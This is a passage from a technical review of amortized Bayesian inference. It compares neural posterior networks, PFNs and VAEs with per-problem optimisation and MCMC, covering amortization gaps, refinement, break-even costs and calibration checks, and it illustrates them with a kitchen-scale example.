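Here σ² is the variance of the measurement noise and κ is the largest prior variance of the error at any temperature. The noise averages out as n grows, but κ does not shrink. All the readings come from one curve, so if a scale reads high at every temperature, its average stays high however many times the inspector tests it.

Young calls the κ term irreducible for networks of this design, but an upper bound cannot establish that. A network could satisfy Young's assumptions and avoid contamination by encoding temperatures and readings in separate coordinates and computing the variance from the temperature coordinates alone. Young's experiment with a trained network is better evidence. When Young redrew the readings at fixed temperatures, the contamination due to the underlying curve stayed near 0.21 from 5 to 1,000 readings, while the part due to noise fell from 0.015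 to 0.0008. That network had not learned to separate temperatures from readings. Young recommends computing the variance from the input locations alone (here, the temperatures), but cautions that this could hurt when the kernel is unknown, since the readings then carry information about how variable the curve is.

The information bottleneck arises because d numbers cannot record the full arrangement of n temperatures. A kernel can be written as a series of basic curves with decreasing weights, and Young assumes that the encoding uses the first d curves. With one input variable, the error from dropping the rest is at most of order e^(−cd²) for the squared-exponential kernel, which describes very smooth functions. For the Matérn kernel with smoothness 3/2, which describes rougher functions, the bound is of order d⁻³, so making d ten times larger reduces the bound by a factor of a thousand.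 Mean pooling loses further information, and Young does not bound that loss.

### Why mean pooling costs 1/(8n)

The amortization gap is easiest to calculate when d = 1. Let temperatures run from 0 to 1 and let the encoding of temperature t be e(t) = √2 cos(πt). The exact posterior variance of z is then

1 / (1 + αv), where v is the average of e(t)² over the tested temperatures

and α grows in proportion to n. Mean pooling gives the network the average of e(t), which does not determine the average of its square. Tests at 0.10 and 0.90 have an average encoding of zero, and so do tests at 0.45 and 0.55. In Young's example the posterior variance is 0.30 for the widely spaced pair and 0.94 for the close pair, but the network has to return the same variance for both.

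The best compromise is to assume the typical value, v = 1. If the temperatures are spread evenly at random, v has mean 1 and variance 1/(2n). For two Gaussians with equal means and a variance ratio r close to 1, the KL divergence is about (r − 1)²/4. When α is large, r is close to v, so the average gap is about a quarter of 1/(2n), or 1/(8n). At n = 100 this gives 0.00125, and Young's simulations give 0.00122. The constant 8 is specific to this cosine curve. For larger d, Young derives a gap that still shrinks as 1/n, but the proof is less complete.

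Second-order pooling averages the products of the encoding's coordinates instead of the coordinates themselves. These averages determine the posterior covariance, so an ideal network would have no gap in the variance. Young states that the gap shrinks as 1/n² with this design and supports the rate numerically. With d = 3, the gap fell as n^(−1.75), compared with n^(−0.81) for mean pooling. The remaining gap seems to come from Young's use of linear regression to predict the covariance, which is not a linear function of the averages.

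These results rest on the strong assumptions that the data come from a Gaussian process with a known kernel, the encoding is linear in the reading, the forecast is linear in z, and the dropped part of the kernel is small compared with the noise. Real neural processes use nonlinear networks throughout, but Young found that trained encoders recovered the leading basic curves well, and the trained network in the contamination experiment had a nonlinear encoder. The terms in the combined result are all upper bounds, so they don't show which source of error is largest in a given network.

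### How PFN error falls with more data

The number of simulated training datasets and the number of rows in the user's dataset affect a PFN's error differently, and *Statistical Foundations of Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (Nagler, 2023) studies both effects. If the network has a fixed number of weights and training finds the exact optimum on m simulated datasets, then under standard regularity conditions the distance between the trained weights and the best possible ones shrinks in proportion to 1/√m.

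In the scales example, if the factory estimates the slope w from m simulated scales, its typical error is 0.5/√m, or 0.005 for 10,000 scales. The resulting KL divergence is smaller, about 0.5/m, because the loss is flat near its minimum. If the architecture is too limited, even the best possible weights may give results far from exact, and more simulation does not help. Nagler also points out that the training of large PFNs never reaches the optimum.

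Nagler then holds the weights fixed and lets the user's dataset grow to n rows. Part of the prediction error is variance, which comes from the particular rows the user happened to collect. Nagler proves that for a one-layer transformer with any bounded weights, the variance vanishes as n grows, because attention gives each row a diminishing share. The rest is bias, which need not vanish. To remove it for a wide range of functions, a predictor must eventually rely only on rows close to the new input, but attention always gives distant rows some influence. In a test of TabPFN, which had trained on datasets of up to about 1,000 rows, the bias stopped falling at about that size. When Nagler gave TabPFN only the nearest rows, the bias kept falling, though the variance was slightly higher.

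### A transformer built by hand

*Transformers Can Learn Posterior Predictive Distributions In-Context* (Kang, Lee and Cheng, 2026) proves that a transformer can compute the posterior predictive distribution of a Gaussian process, by constructing weights that do so. Proofs about the best possible weights do not show this. The forecast's mean and variance both require solving a system of linear equations, which the transformer does by Richardson iteration, with one step per layer.

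For the scale that read 2, the posterior mean u solves 2u = 2. The iteration starts at u = 0 and repeatedly adds η(2 − 2u), where η is a step size stored in the weights. With η = 0.4 the values are 0.8, 0.96 and 0.992, and each layer cuts the error to a fifth. A final small network then converts the mean and variance into probabilities for C bins, as in a PFN. Kang and colleagues bound the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to any event, by a constant times

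e^(−(1−ρ)L) + δ + 1/C + ε

where L is the number of layers, ρ is the factor by which each step shrinks the error, δ is the error of the final network, and ε is the probability outside the range of the bins.

The construction also suggests why a PFN might fail on datasets larger than those in its training. With n readings of one scale, each step multiplies the error by 1 − η(n + 1). At η = 0.4 and n = 10 this is −3.4, so the iteration diverges. Normalised attention divides by the total attention weight, which changes the factor to 1 − η(n + 1)/n. This is 0.56 in the same example, and at this η it stays below 0.6 in absolute value for any n. Trained networks without normalisation also had large errors outside their training range, while those with it were stable.

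Even with normalisation, the equations become harder to solve as n grows when the inputs differ and the kernel is smooth. Kang and colleagues prove that a number of layers proportional to n log(1/error) is enough for their own construction, which uses a single step size. This scaling cannot describe practical PFNs, since the second version of TabPFN has 12 layers and remains competitive on datasets of up to 10,000 rows.

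### The intended target and the trained one

*Characterizing the Separability Gap in Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (Kobialka, Hülskamp and colleagues, 2026) shows that the target of PFN training often differs from the one usually described in theory, which is an average over the posterior given the user's dataset. The network also receives the new input, so the ideal network uses that input as further evidence about which process generated the data.

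Suppose a PFN predicts whether a scale is faulty from whether it is heavy or light. After reading the user's dataset, two explanations are equally likely. Under one, 20% of scales are heavy and 20% are faulty, and under the other both figures are 80%. Weight has no effect on faults within either explanation. The intended prediction for a new heavy scale is 50%. A heavy scale is four times as likely under the explanation with more faults, however, so the trained network should answer 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 20% = 68%. In general, the difference between the trained and intended predictions is

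Cov(p(y | x), p(x)) / E[p(x)]

with the covariance and the mean taken over the posterior given the dataset. In the example this is 0.09/0.5 = 0.18.

The difference is always zero if the prior is separable, meaning that it draws the input distribution independently of the labelling rule. Nagler noted this condition in 2023 and called the alternative unintuitive. Kobialka and colleagues prove that a mixture of separable generators is separable only if the generators share a prior over input distributions or a prior over labelling rules. The priors of TabPFN and several competing models mix generators that differ in both.

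The 68% is the correct Bayesian answer if the new scale is drawn at random from the same process. It is wrong if someone chose the scale, because the choice then reveals nothing about the process. This happens in Bayesian optimisation, where an algorithm picks which input to test next.

As the dataset grows and the posterior settles on one explanation, the two predictions converge for typical inputs. But if no process in the prior matches the real one, the posterior may settle on an explanation that fits the inputs well and the labels badly, and the resulting loss in label accuracy can be arbitrarily large. Kobialka and colleagues do not know how much either effect harms production models.

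The distinction also matters for measuring the amortization error, the average distance between a network's answers and the exact answers it was trained to approximate. Kobialka and colleagues call this the amortization gap, although it also includes any approximation gap. In one small example with two labelled rows, measuring a PFN's error against the intended prediction, instead of the one it was trained to approximate, overstated the error by a factor of about 95.

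### Stored solutions against extra steps

*Memory–Computation Tradeoffs in Semi Amortized Parametric Optimization* (Pan, Castellano and colleagues, 2026) proves how far refinement can make up for a rough first answer. The paper considers a family of convex optimisation problems indexed by p numbers. The method solves M of these problems exactly in advance, on a grid, and stores the solutions. For each new problem, it starts from the stored solution to the nearest grid problem and takes K gradient steps.

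If the objectives are strongly convex (curved at least as much as a fixed parabola), each gradient descent step shrinks the error by a factor ρ. The number of stored solutions M needed to bring every problem within ε of its optimal value after K steps is at most of order (ρ^K/ε)^p and at least of order (ρ^K/√ε)^p. With ρ = 0.77, ε = 0.001, p = 2 and the constants set to 1, the upper bound is a million stored solutions without refinement and about 5,400 with ten steps. From the 27th step onwards, gradient descent reaches the target without stored solutions.

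Storing solutions helps more when the objective is flatter near its minimum, because gradient descent is then slow. In Pan and colleagues' experiments, storing more solutions barely reduced the number of steps for ordinary ridge regression, but reduced it substantially for flatter versions of the problem. According to the break-even formula, if computing each stored solution takes as much computation as solving a new problem from scratch, the method saves computation overall only after more than M problems.

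Per-problem variational inference is an optimisation of this kind, with the data as the index. The ELBO for the scales is concave, so the result applies as long as s stays within a range that excludes zero. The result does not apply to a single Gaussian fitted to two peaks, which has two local optima, or to most models that contain neural networks. The method also relies on a lookup table whose size grows exponentially with p. Refinement of this kind raises the ELBO only within the chosen family, so it can close the amortization gap but not the approximation gap.

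### Whether training finds the good solutions

Most of these results describe the best network of a given design or weights chosen by hand. Margossian and Blei prove that a suitable function exists, Young calculates the gap of the best possible estimator, and Nagler assumes that training reaches the optimum. Actual training starts from random weights and follows noisy gradients of a loss with many local minima. Kang and colleagues state that their construction does not imply that ordinary training finds it, and they leave this as an open problem. When they trained networks with a similar structure, the error fell with depth roughly as a power law, whereas their bound falls exponentially.

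Margossian and Blei found that a small network could match separate optimisation in a nonlinear model with 10,000 data points, but some runs had not converged after 20,000 steps, depending on the random starting weights. Separate optimisation was much less sensitive to its starting point. Wider networks often converged faster, but *Amortized Inference Regularization* argues that an overly flexible recognition network can overfit the training data, and proposes deliberately restricting its flexibility.

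The theorems also provide little information about any particular dataset. Apart from Pan and colleagues' bound, which covers every problem in the chosen range, they mostly concern averages over data the model generates, or limits as the amount of data grows.

Variational methods at least allow a simple check. After training the network, one can optimise the approximation separately for some data points, starting from the network's outputs, and see whether the ELBO rises. Margossian and Blei suggest this test but note that on a difficult objective the ELBO may not improve for many steps, so a short run can miss a real gap.

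## Experiments that measure the gap and the cost of closing it

Margossian and Blei suggest measuring a trained network's amortization gap by optimising the approximation separately for some data points and seeing how far the ELBO rises. *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders* (Cremer, Li and Duvenaud, 2018) had already made this comparison for several image models. It also estimated log p(x) to separate the error caused by the encoder from the error caused by the family of distributions.

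### The two gaps in variational autoencoders

Cremer and colleagues trained each VAE in the usual way, froze it, and computed three quantities for every image in a sample:

- the ELBO of the encoder's output
- the best ELBO within the same family, which they found by starting from N(0, 1) for each hidden variable and adjusting the means and variances for that one image until the ELBO stopped rising
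- an estimate of log p(x)

The amortization gap lies between the two ELBOs, and the approximation gap between the best ELBO and log p(x).

Cremer and colleagues estimated log p(x) with annealed importance sampling, which moves draws from the prior towards the posterior through a series of intermediate distributions, with MCMC steps at each stage. Each draw accumulates a weight along the way, and the weights give an estimate of p(x) that does not depend on the encoder. Cremer and colleagues ran 100 chains per image through 10,000 intermediate distributions. Since the estimate of log p(x) tends to be too low, they checked it on images simulated from the model. The true hidden variables are known for these images, so the chains can also run backwards and give an upper bound. The lower and upper bounds differed by less than 0.1 nats (natural-log units) for the simpler image sets and by less than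 1 nat for the hardest one.

The image sets were MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and a version of CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) with one bit per colour channel. Two models were trained on each set, one with a Gaussian that treats the hidden variables as independent and the other with a normalizing flow.

| Images | Family used in training | Approximation gap (nats) | Amortization gap (nats) |
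|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Gaussian | 1.43 | 1.34 |
| MNIST | Flow | 1.44 | 1.41 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Gaussian | 3.06 | 4.22 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Flow | 1.69 | 4.66 |
| 3-bit CIFAR | Gaussian | 14.75 | 37.47 |
| 3-bit CIFAR | Flow | 1.60 | 42.12 |

The two gaps are about equal on the digits, but the amortization gap accounts for most of the error on the photographs. The total for the Gaussian model is 52 nats over 50 hidden variables, or about one nat each. In one dimension, a Gaussian of the right width has a divergence of one nat when its mean is off by about 1.4 standard deviations.

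On the photographs, the flow removed most of the approximation gap, but the amortization gap grew by nearly five nats, and the estimated log-probability of the images was slightly lower than with the Gaussian. A researcher who measured only the total gap might have credited the flow with an improvement and then tried an even more flexible family, even though the encoder was the larger problem.

The amortization gap is the more reliable of the two measurements because it is a difference between two ELBOs, which does not depend on the estimate of log p(x). If the separate optimisation stopped short of the best ELBO, the true gap is larger than the reported one. The small sample is a weakness. Optimising each image separately takes a lot of computation, so the averages cover 1,000 images each for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and only 100 for the photographs. All were training images, on which an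 encoder should do best.

### What makes the gaps larger or smaller

As expected, increasing the encoder from 200 to 500 units per layer reduced the Gaussian model's amortization gap, from 1.34 to 1.11 nats on MNIST and from 4.22 to 3.09 on Fashion-MNIST. The approximation gap did not fall.

A flow also adds capacity to the encoder, which makes some reported benefits of flexible families hard to interpret. Cremer and colleagues trained a VAE on MNIST, kept its decoder fixed so that the true posteriors stayed the same, and replaced its encoder with a deliberately weak one that had no hidden layers. The amortization gap was 43.22 nats with a Gaussian output and 12.86 with a flow. With the flow, the approximation gap fell only from 1.91 to 0.43. Most of the gain therefore came from the flow's extra adjustable weights, which compensated for the weak encoder.

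The generative model also adapts to the family. On MNIST, the best Gaussian came within 1.43 nats of matching the posteriors of a model trained with a Gaussian family, but fell 24.6 nats short for a model trained with a flow. The decoder had evidently learned posteriors that suited its training family, much as the wake phase of wake-sleep favours models that the recognition network can handle. More powerful decoders adapted better. With a Gaussian family, the approximation gap was 3.90 nats for a decoder with no hidden layers, 1.83 with two and 1.63 with four. Training can shrink the approximation gap by changing the model, which helps explain why the amortization gap tends to be the larger of the two. A small approximation gap is therefore partly a sign that the model has learned simpler posteriors than it otherwise would have.

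### Why a weaker encoder can give a better model

A larger encoder can overfit the training images, which limits the benefit these results seem to show. Cremer and colleagues tracked both gaps while training on 50,000 Fashion-MNIST images, measuring them on 100 training images and 100 held-out images. The approximation gap was about the same for both groups, but the encoder overfitted more than the decoder. By the end of training, a model with a larger encoder and a model with a flow gave the held-out images similar log-probabilities. The model with the larger encoder had a much lower ELBO on those images, however, because its encoder's good approximations for the training images did not carry over.

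*Amortized Inference Regularization*, the 2018 paper that warned against overly flexible recognition networks, goes further and finds that restricting the encoder can raise the log-probability that the generative model gives to test images. This is surprising if one thinks of the encoder as only a tool for computing posteriors. The reason is in the training objective. For a generative model p and a set Q of functions that the encoder is able to represent, the best average ELBO is

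average of log p(x) − min over q in Q of the average of KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z | x))

As a function of p, the second term penalises generative models whose posteriors the encoder cannot reproduce. If Q contains every possible function, the penalty depends only on the shape of each posterior. If Q contains only smooth functions, which give similar images similar posteriors, the penalty also applies to any model whose posterior changes abruptly between similar images. A decoder that memorises individual training images tends to need such changes, so the restriction discourages memorising but worsens the fit to the training data. Adding noise to the encoder's inputs is one simple way to impose the smoothness.

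The two findings are compatible, because one concerns the accuracy of inference on training images and the other the quality of the model on new images. But the case for a weaker encoder depends on the encoder and decoder learning together from a limited dataset. A factory with a finished simulator gains nothing by restricting its network, since its model is already fixed and it can simulate as many scales as it likes. If simulations are slow and the factory has only a few thousand, the network can overfit, but this affects only its posteriors, not the simulator.

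### Refinement by gradient steps

The most direct way to close the amortization gap for one problem is to keep optimizing from the network's answer. For the scale that read 2 grams, the half-trained encoder gives a mean of 0.8. The slope of the ELBO in the mean m is 2 − 2m, so gradient steps of size 0.25 move the mean to 0.9, 0.95 and 0.975, halving the error each time. Getting within 0.01 of the right answer takes five steps from the encoder's output and seven from the prior mean of 0, so the encoder saves only two steps.

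This matches what Pan and colleagues found for ordinary ridge regression. A better starting point matters more when the objective has many local optima or when only a few steps can be run.

Yamaguti (2026), in *Amortized Set Prediction for Inverse IFS Reconstruction from Density Maps*, studies how to find the transformations that generate a given fractal, a problem with many local optima. Repeatedly applying a few shrinking transformations draws a self-similar fractal quickly, but recovering them from a picture is hard. Yamaguti's network predicts the transformations in one pass, and gradient steps then reduce the difference between the redrawn picture and the original. Refinement from the network's prediction gave better reconstructions than optimisation from random starts, even when the random starts had twice the computing time. Over 1,000 steps it also reached high-quality solutions more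 often, so the network did more than save time. On another group's benchmark, about a minute of refinement per picture matched the average accuracy of an hour-long search, although the search was better on most individual fractals.

Yamaguti found that a network trained to reproduce the picture gave better answers in one pass than a network trained to match the true transformations, but refining the first network's answers led to poorer local optima than refining the second's. Ranking networks by their unrefined accuracy can therefore pick the wrong one when the answers will be refined.

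A VAE can also refine its approximate posteriors during training. For each image, a semi-amortized autoencoder takes some gradient steps from the encoder's output and updates the decoder with the refined approximation. Cremer and colleagues describe a 2017 method of this kind by Krishnan, Liang and Hoffman, which improved training on sparse data with many variables. Its advantage came early in training, when the encoder's random starting weights do most harm. Another 2017 method, by Hoffman, runs MCMC from the encoder's output instead. Every gradient step needs another forward and backward pass through the decoder, so twenty steps per image make the decoder's share of the work about twenty times larger. The same increase applies after training if the analyst wants refined posteriors then too.

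### Refinement by importance sampling

Importance sampling can also correct for the approximation gap, which gradient steps leave in place. The analyst draws θ₁, …, θ_K from the network's output distribution q and gives each draw a weight w_k, the prior times the likelihood divided by q, as in reweighted wake-sleep. Weighted averages of the draws approach the exact posterior values as K grows, if q covers the whole posterior. The effective sample size, (Σ w_k)² / Σ w_k², estimates how many exact posterior draws would be as informative as the weighted ones. If the network outputs N(0.8, 1/2) for the scale whose posterior is N(1, 1/2), then 1,000 weighted draws are equivalent to about 920 exact ones. The method only works when the likelihood can be evaluated, which rules out many simulators.

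A posterior that is too narrow is much more harmful here than one that is too wide. If the true posterior has mean 1 and variance 1/2, and the network gets the mean right but gives a variance of 1, then 1,000 draws still have an effective sample size of about 870. If the network's variance is 1/4 or less, the weights have infinite variance, and a few rare draws in the tails dominate the estimate however many draws the analyst takes. Networks trained with the forward KL divergence tend to give posteriors that are too wide, so they should make better starting points than approximations fitted with the reverse divergence.

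Ko and Domke tested this with their network for many model types. They applied importance sampling both to its Gaussian output and to Gaussians fitted to each problem by reverse KL. On problems with very little data or with several types of likelihood, the network's output gave lower errors in less total time. Fitting the reverse-KL Gaussian for longer did not reliably make it a better starting point. On problems with plenty of data, the final errors were similar, presumably because those posteriors are close to Gaussian and both methods find nearly the same Gaussian.

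Refinement can also replace some of the training. When Ko and Domke added a new type of likelihood, retraining the whole network took 8.4 GPU-hours and gave an error in the posterior mean of 0.079. Training only a new adapter took about 60% as long and gave an error of 0.117. After importance sampling with 4,096 draws, the errors fell to 0.033 and 0.032, so full retraining did not lower the final error.

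### Sending the failures to MCMC

Neither kind of refinement has to run on every problem. An analyst can take the network's draws, compute their importance weights, accept the problems where the effective sample size is high, and run MCMC on the rest. The saving then depends on the share of problems that fail the check. If the share is f, the average cost per problem is a + fc instead of a, and the break-even count becomes

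N = T / ((1 − f)c − a)

For the factory whose network took 10 hours to train and whose MCMC runs take two minutes, the break-even count is 301 scales if none need MCMC, 334 if a tenth do, and about 600 if half do. The fallback is therefore practical even with a fairly unreliable network, as long as the check catches the failures.

Checking the importance weights does not catch every bad approximation. If the posterior has peaks at −3 and 3 and the network outputs N(3, 1), every draw comes from the neighbourhood of 3, where the ratio of the two densities is almost constant. The weights therefore look perfect even though half of the posterior is missing. Cremer and colleagues give the same warning about judging an importance sampler by the variance of its weights. Starting an MCMC chain at the network's draws shortens the run, but the chain can then miss the same peak. A cautious analyst would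 also run MCMC on some of the problems that pass the check, with starting points spread over the prior.

### How accuracy compares with MCMC

Ko and Domke compared their network with the No-U-Turn Sampler (NUTS), a form of MCMC, and with Gaussian variational inference fitted to each problem. One pass through the network takes about 15 milliseconds. On 144 synthetic problems, a single pass gave errors of the same order as long variational fits, and importance sampling then improved the answers quickly. Given enough time, NUTS was more accurate on the problems with little data or mixed likelihoods. On 12 regression and classification problems with real data, the network with importance sampling had a lower error than every competitor at the longest running time tested. It used up to 500 million draws per problem and took 2 to 10 seconds.

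They also tested the network on problems larger than any in its training, with up to 32 unknowns and 512 observations. The table gives the sliced Wasserstein distance to the posterior from very long NUTS runs, which is how far one set of samples would have to move to match another, averaged over many one-dimensional projections. Lower is better.

| Problems with more... | Network alone | Network with importance sampling | NUTS | Variational inference |
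|---|---|---|---|---|
| observations | 0.027 | 0.0013 | 0.0025 | 0.0025 |
| unknowns | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.012 | 0.042 |
| of both | 0.040 | 0.0039 | 0.0052 | 0.0041 |

The refined network took under half a second per problem, whereas NUTS took between 95 and 308 seconds. But the network ran on a data-centre graphics processor and NUTS on a single processor core, so the ratio of running times overstates how much money the network saves. Adding unknowns made problems harder for the network than adding observations did. With more unknowns, importance sampling improved the posterior means but made the covariances worse. This is a known weakness of importance sampling, whose weights become more uneven as the number of unknowns grows.

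A method can also avoid training but take longer on each problem. On the same 144 synthetic problems, Vetter and colleagues' TabPFN-based method took 115 seconds per posterior with 10,000 simulations. Its error was 0.076, nearly twice the 0.041 of Ko and Domke's network. It may still be the better choice when there are only a few datasets.

Shreshtth, Hazra and Mukherjee (2026), in *Neural Architectures for Amortized Bayesian Inference*, compared amortized inference with MCMC on a posterior that is difficult for both. Two regression coefficients have a prior with eight separate peaks arranged in a circle, and a network trained by flow matching infers them from data. The network found all eight peaks. Its KL divergence from the true posterior was 0.273, against 0.254 for MCMC, and it took 0.82 seconds per problem, against 2.76 for MCMC. The difference in accuracy is small, but the MCMC result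 is a poor benchmark because a long enough chain would have a divergence close to zero. Either the chain was probably too short or the divergence was only roughly estimated.

Another experiment by Shreshtth and colleagues shows how quickly accuracy can fall as the problems become more varied. Each problem was a regression with 20 coefficients and 10 to 30 observations, and the true coefficients were always one of K fixed lists. They compared two networks with ridge regression, a standard method that fits each problem separately and does not use the fact that only K answers are possible. One network adds up an encoding of each observation (Deep Sets), and the other uses attention (a Set Transformer). They measured accuracy by average squared error.

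| Number of possible answers, K | Ridge regression | Deep Sets | Set Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.03 | 0.25 | 0.04 |
| 10 | 5.25 | 1.03 | 0.10 |
| 50 | 4.82 | 6.24 | 2.37 |

At K = 50, Deep Sets did worse than ridge regression, and its 95% intervals contained the true value only 32% of the time, so Shreshtth and colleagues' conclusion that both networks still generalise there is generous to Deep Sets. An exact Bayesian calculation given the 50 lists would almost always pick the right one from ten observations, because the lists are far apart compared with the noise. Nearly all of the networks' error at K = 50 is therefore amortization error.

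### Finding which part of the network failed

When a network's posterior is too wide, its total error does not show what to fix. Most networks for whole datasets have a summary network that compresses the data and an inference network that turns the summary into a posterior. Olischläger, Jedhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Representation Gaps in Amortized Bayesian Inference with Auxiliary Supervision*, provide a way to tell the two apart. If s(x) is the summary, even a perfect inference network can only return p(θ | s(x)), so the summary alone causes an average error of

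E[KL(p(θ | x) ‖ p(θ | s(x)))]

which is zero only if the summary keeps everything in the data that bears on θ.

Training can get stuck with a poor summary. Suppose the inspector wants to estimate a scale's offset and how much its readings scatter, and the summary network outputs two numbers. Early in training, one number comes to track the average reading, which is informative about the offset, while the other is still noise. The inference network learns to ignore the noisy number and returns the prior for the scatter. Because changing that number now barely affects the inference network's output, the summary network gets almost no training signal to improve it, and progress on the scatter almost stops.

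The diagnostic of Olischläger and colleagues uses canonical correlations. An analyst computes summaries for many datasets, along with posterior means from a reference method such as MCMC. The analyst then finds the combination of parameters that is hardest to predict from a linear combination of the summary numbers, and reports the correlation between the two. A value near 1 means that the summary keeps every parameter, so any remaining error comes from the inference network. A low value means that at least one parameter, or a combination of them, is missing from the summary or is present only in a form that a linear combination can't recover. The true parameters of simulated datasets can replace the reference posterior means, but then even a perfect summary scores below 1. For a single reading of a kitchen scale, the highest possible score is √(1/2), or 0.71.

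Olischläger and colleagues inferred 17 unknowns from simulated telescope images of galaxies whose gravity bends the light of galaxies behind them. The lowest correlation was 0.61 with a normalizing flow and 0.73 with flow matching. They then added a term to the training loss that requires part of the summary to predict the posterior mean. This raised the lowest correlation to at least 0.87 and made the posteriors for the two hardest parameters much narrower. In a model of human decisions and brain signals, the posteriors for two of the seven parameters stayed nearly as wide as the priors for thousands of training steps, and started to improve at a different point in each run. With the extra term, they improved at once. The problem appeared even in a simple case, where the unknowns were the means of Gaussian data and the posterior had a formula, and it persisted with 100,000 training simulations.

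The diagnostic was also informative where the extra term did little to help. In a study of how contact between wild mice spreads gut bacteria, three of four summary networks already had high correlations, and the term did not improve them. The fourth had clearly worse results and improved only a little with the term, so a different architecture is a more promising fix for that network.

### Measured break-even counts

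*Neural Dual Bounds* (Vyas, Malhotra and colleagues, 2026) measured break-even counts with unusual care, for a task related to posterior inference. The task is to find the most probable joint setting of many discrete variables in a graphical model, subject to a constraint. Finding it exactly is generally infeasible, so a standard algorithm computes an upper bound on its log-probability and tightens the bound with each iteration. The network predicts a starting point for this algorithm. It offsets anything it adds to one part of the model by subtracting the same amount from a neighbouring part, so the bound is valid even if the network's weights are random, and a bad prediction only makes the algorithm take longer.

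Vyas and colleagues tested 15 models, each with a network that stayed fixed after training and with one that kept learning as it was used. They counted how many queries it would take to make up for the training, requiring each run to come within 0.01 of the best possible bound. Only 5 of the 30 combinations made up for it, all with the fixed network. Four of the five models were Bayesian networks, which needed 3,215, 15,278, 19,805 and 26,968 queries. The fifth, an image-segmentation model, needed about 1.5 million.

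The savings are rare even though one pass through the network takes under half a millisecond and an iteration of the algorithm takes between 1.6 and 131 milliseconds. The objective is convex, so a run from any starting point approaches the same optimum. A better start helps mainly in the first few dozen iterations, as in the scale example, and the advantage has often gone by the time the bound is tight. On one segmentation model, the typical run took 20 iterations from the standard start and 39 from the network's. The version that kept learning saved more iterations, but the learning took too long to make up for it. On another segmentation model, each update took at least 232 milliseconds and saved iterations that would have taken 211.

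An earlier version of the analysis rounded each run's iteration count up to the next of a few checkpoints, which hid many of the savings and made the break-even counts look worse than they were. Vyas and colleagues now record the exact iteration at which a run reaches the target, and compare the methods on identical queries. They also include runs that never reach the target. The standard algorithm failed more often on some models, so dropping failed runs would have judged it on an easier set of queries.

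The choice of competing method can matter even more. *An Amortized Efficiency Threshold for Comparing Neural and Heuristic Solvers* (Afifi, 2026) applies the break-even formula to the energy used in planning delivery routes, and requires both methods to come within 5% of the best known routes. Training a network for 50 customers took 4.62 megajoules. The network then used 6.6 joules per problem, against 40.7 for a conventional search limited to 10 seconds, so it made up for its training energy after about 135,000 problems. But a search of only ten iterations also met the 5% requirement and used just 0.18 joules per problem. None of the networks Afifi tested could ever make up for their training energy against that search. Similarly, a break-even count against MCMC will be too low if the chain runs far longer than the required accuracy calls for.

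Published running times give rough estimates of how many problems a network must solve to make up for its training time. On problems with more observations than in training, Ko and Domke's network would make up for its day of training after about 900 problems compared with NUTS, and about 2,700 compared with variational inference, if an hour on a graphics processor counted the same as an hour on one ordinary core. Those problems could come from any model the network accepts, so it can reach these totals more easily than a network tied to one model. The network of Shreshtth and colleagues saves 1.94 seconds per problem, so it must solve about 1,860 problems to make up for each hour of training.

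Break-even counts usually leave out much of the computation needed to get the first working network. Afifi counts the energy for training one model from start to finish, and states that this excludes designing the architecture, searching for good settings and evaluating the results. The break-even count is proportional to T, so leaving out part of T lowers the count in the same proportion. If the factory had to train twenty networks for ten hours each to find a good one, its break-even count would be about 6,000 scales instead of 301. T should also include the simulations when the simulator is slow, and the MCMC runs that the analyst uses to check the network.

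The count also depends on which hardware the measurement includes. On a second computer, Afifi's count for 50 customers was about 23,200 instead of 135,000. This is partly because the measurement there included the graphics processor, which sat idle during the conventional search, and so raised the figure for the search.

If a network has to be retrained after every R problems, it saves time only when T / R is less than c − a. If the factory changes supplier after every 250 scales and trains a new network each time, training takes 144 seconds per scale. That is longer than the two minutes of MCMC it replaces, so the network never saves time, however many scales there are.

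## Tests of calibration and of mismatched data

A break-even count is meaningful only if the network's answers are good enough to use. An analyst can check them against long MCMC runs, but only for models with a usable likelihood and for as many datasets as time allows. The true parameters of simulated data are known, so an analyst can also run the network on thousands of simulated datasets and count how often the true values fall within the network's credible regions.

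### Expected coverage

A 90% region should contain the true value 90% of the time. Hermans, Delaunoy and colleagues (2021), in *A Trust Crisis In Simulation-Based Inference?*, call the actual share the expected coverage and estimate it as follows:

1. Draw a parameter value θ from the prior and simulate data x from it.
2. Run the network on x and find the smallest region that holds 90% of the probability in its output.
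3. Record whether θ lies in that region.
4. Repeat for many pairs and compute the share of regions that contain θ.

For the kitchen scales, the exact posterior is N(x/2, 1/2) and its 90% region is x/2 ± 1.16 grams. If a network gets the mean right but outputs a variance of 1/4, its 90% regions extend only 0.82 grams either side of the mean and contain the true offset 76% of the time, so the network is overconfident. If it outputs a variance of 1, the regions contain the offset 98% of the time. Hermans and colleagues call an estimator conservative if its coverage is at least the stated level.

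They argue that posteriors in science should be conservative. A region that is too narrow can rule out the true value and send research in the wrong direction, while one that is too wide only leaves in some false values. This is reasonable for measuring a physical constant, but less so for some decisions. A factory that scraps any scale whose region reaches 2 grams would throw away good scales if the regions were too wide.

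The analyst can also use the test to correct the regions. The 98% regions of the network with variance 1/4 are ± 1.16 grams wide, and the analyst can report them as 90% regions. This correction is right on average, but not necessarily for any particular reading.

### Simulation-based calibration

Simulation-based calibration (SBC) checks the whole distribution instead of one region at a time. Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues trace it to a 2006 proposal for testing Bayesian software (*Posterior SBC*, 2025). For each simulated pair (θ, x), the analyst draws many values from the network's posterior and computes the rank of the true θ, which is the share of draws below it. If the posterior is exact, the true θ and the draws come from the same distribution given x. The true θ is then equally likely to fall anywhere among the draws, so over many pairs the ranks are uniform between 0 and 1.

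Here are three simulated scales, with ranks from the exact posterior and from the network whose variance is 1/4.

| Offset θ | Reading x | Rank, exact posterior | Rank, variance of 1/4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| 1.9 | 2.0 | 0.90 | 0.96 |

The narrow posterior moves every rank away from the middle. Over thousands of scales, 24% of its ranks fall below 0.05 or above 0.95, instead of the expected 10%, and their histogram is U-shaped. A posterior that is too wide gives a histogram with a hump in the middle, and one that is consistently too high gives too many low ranks.

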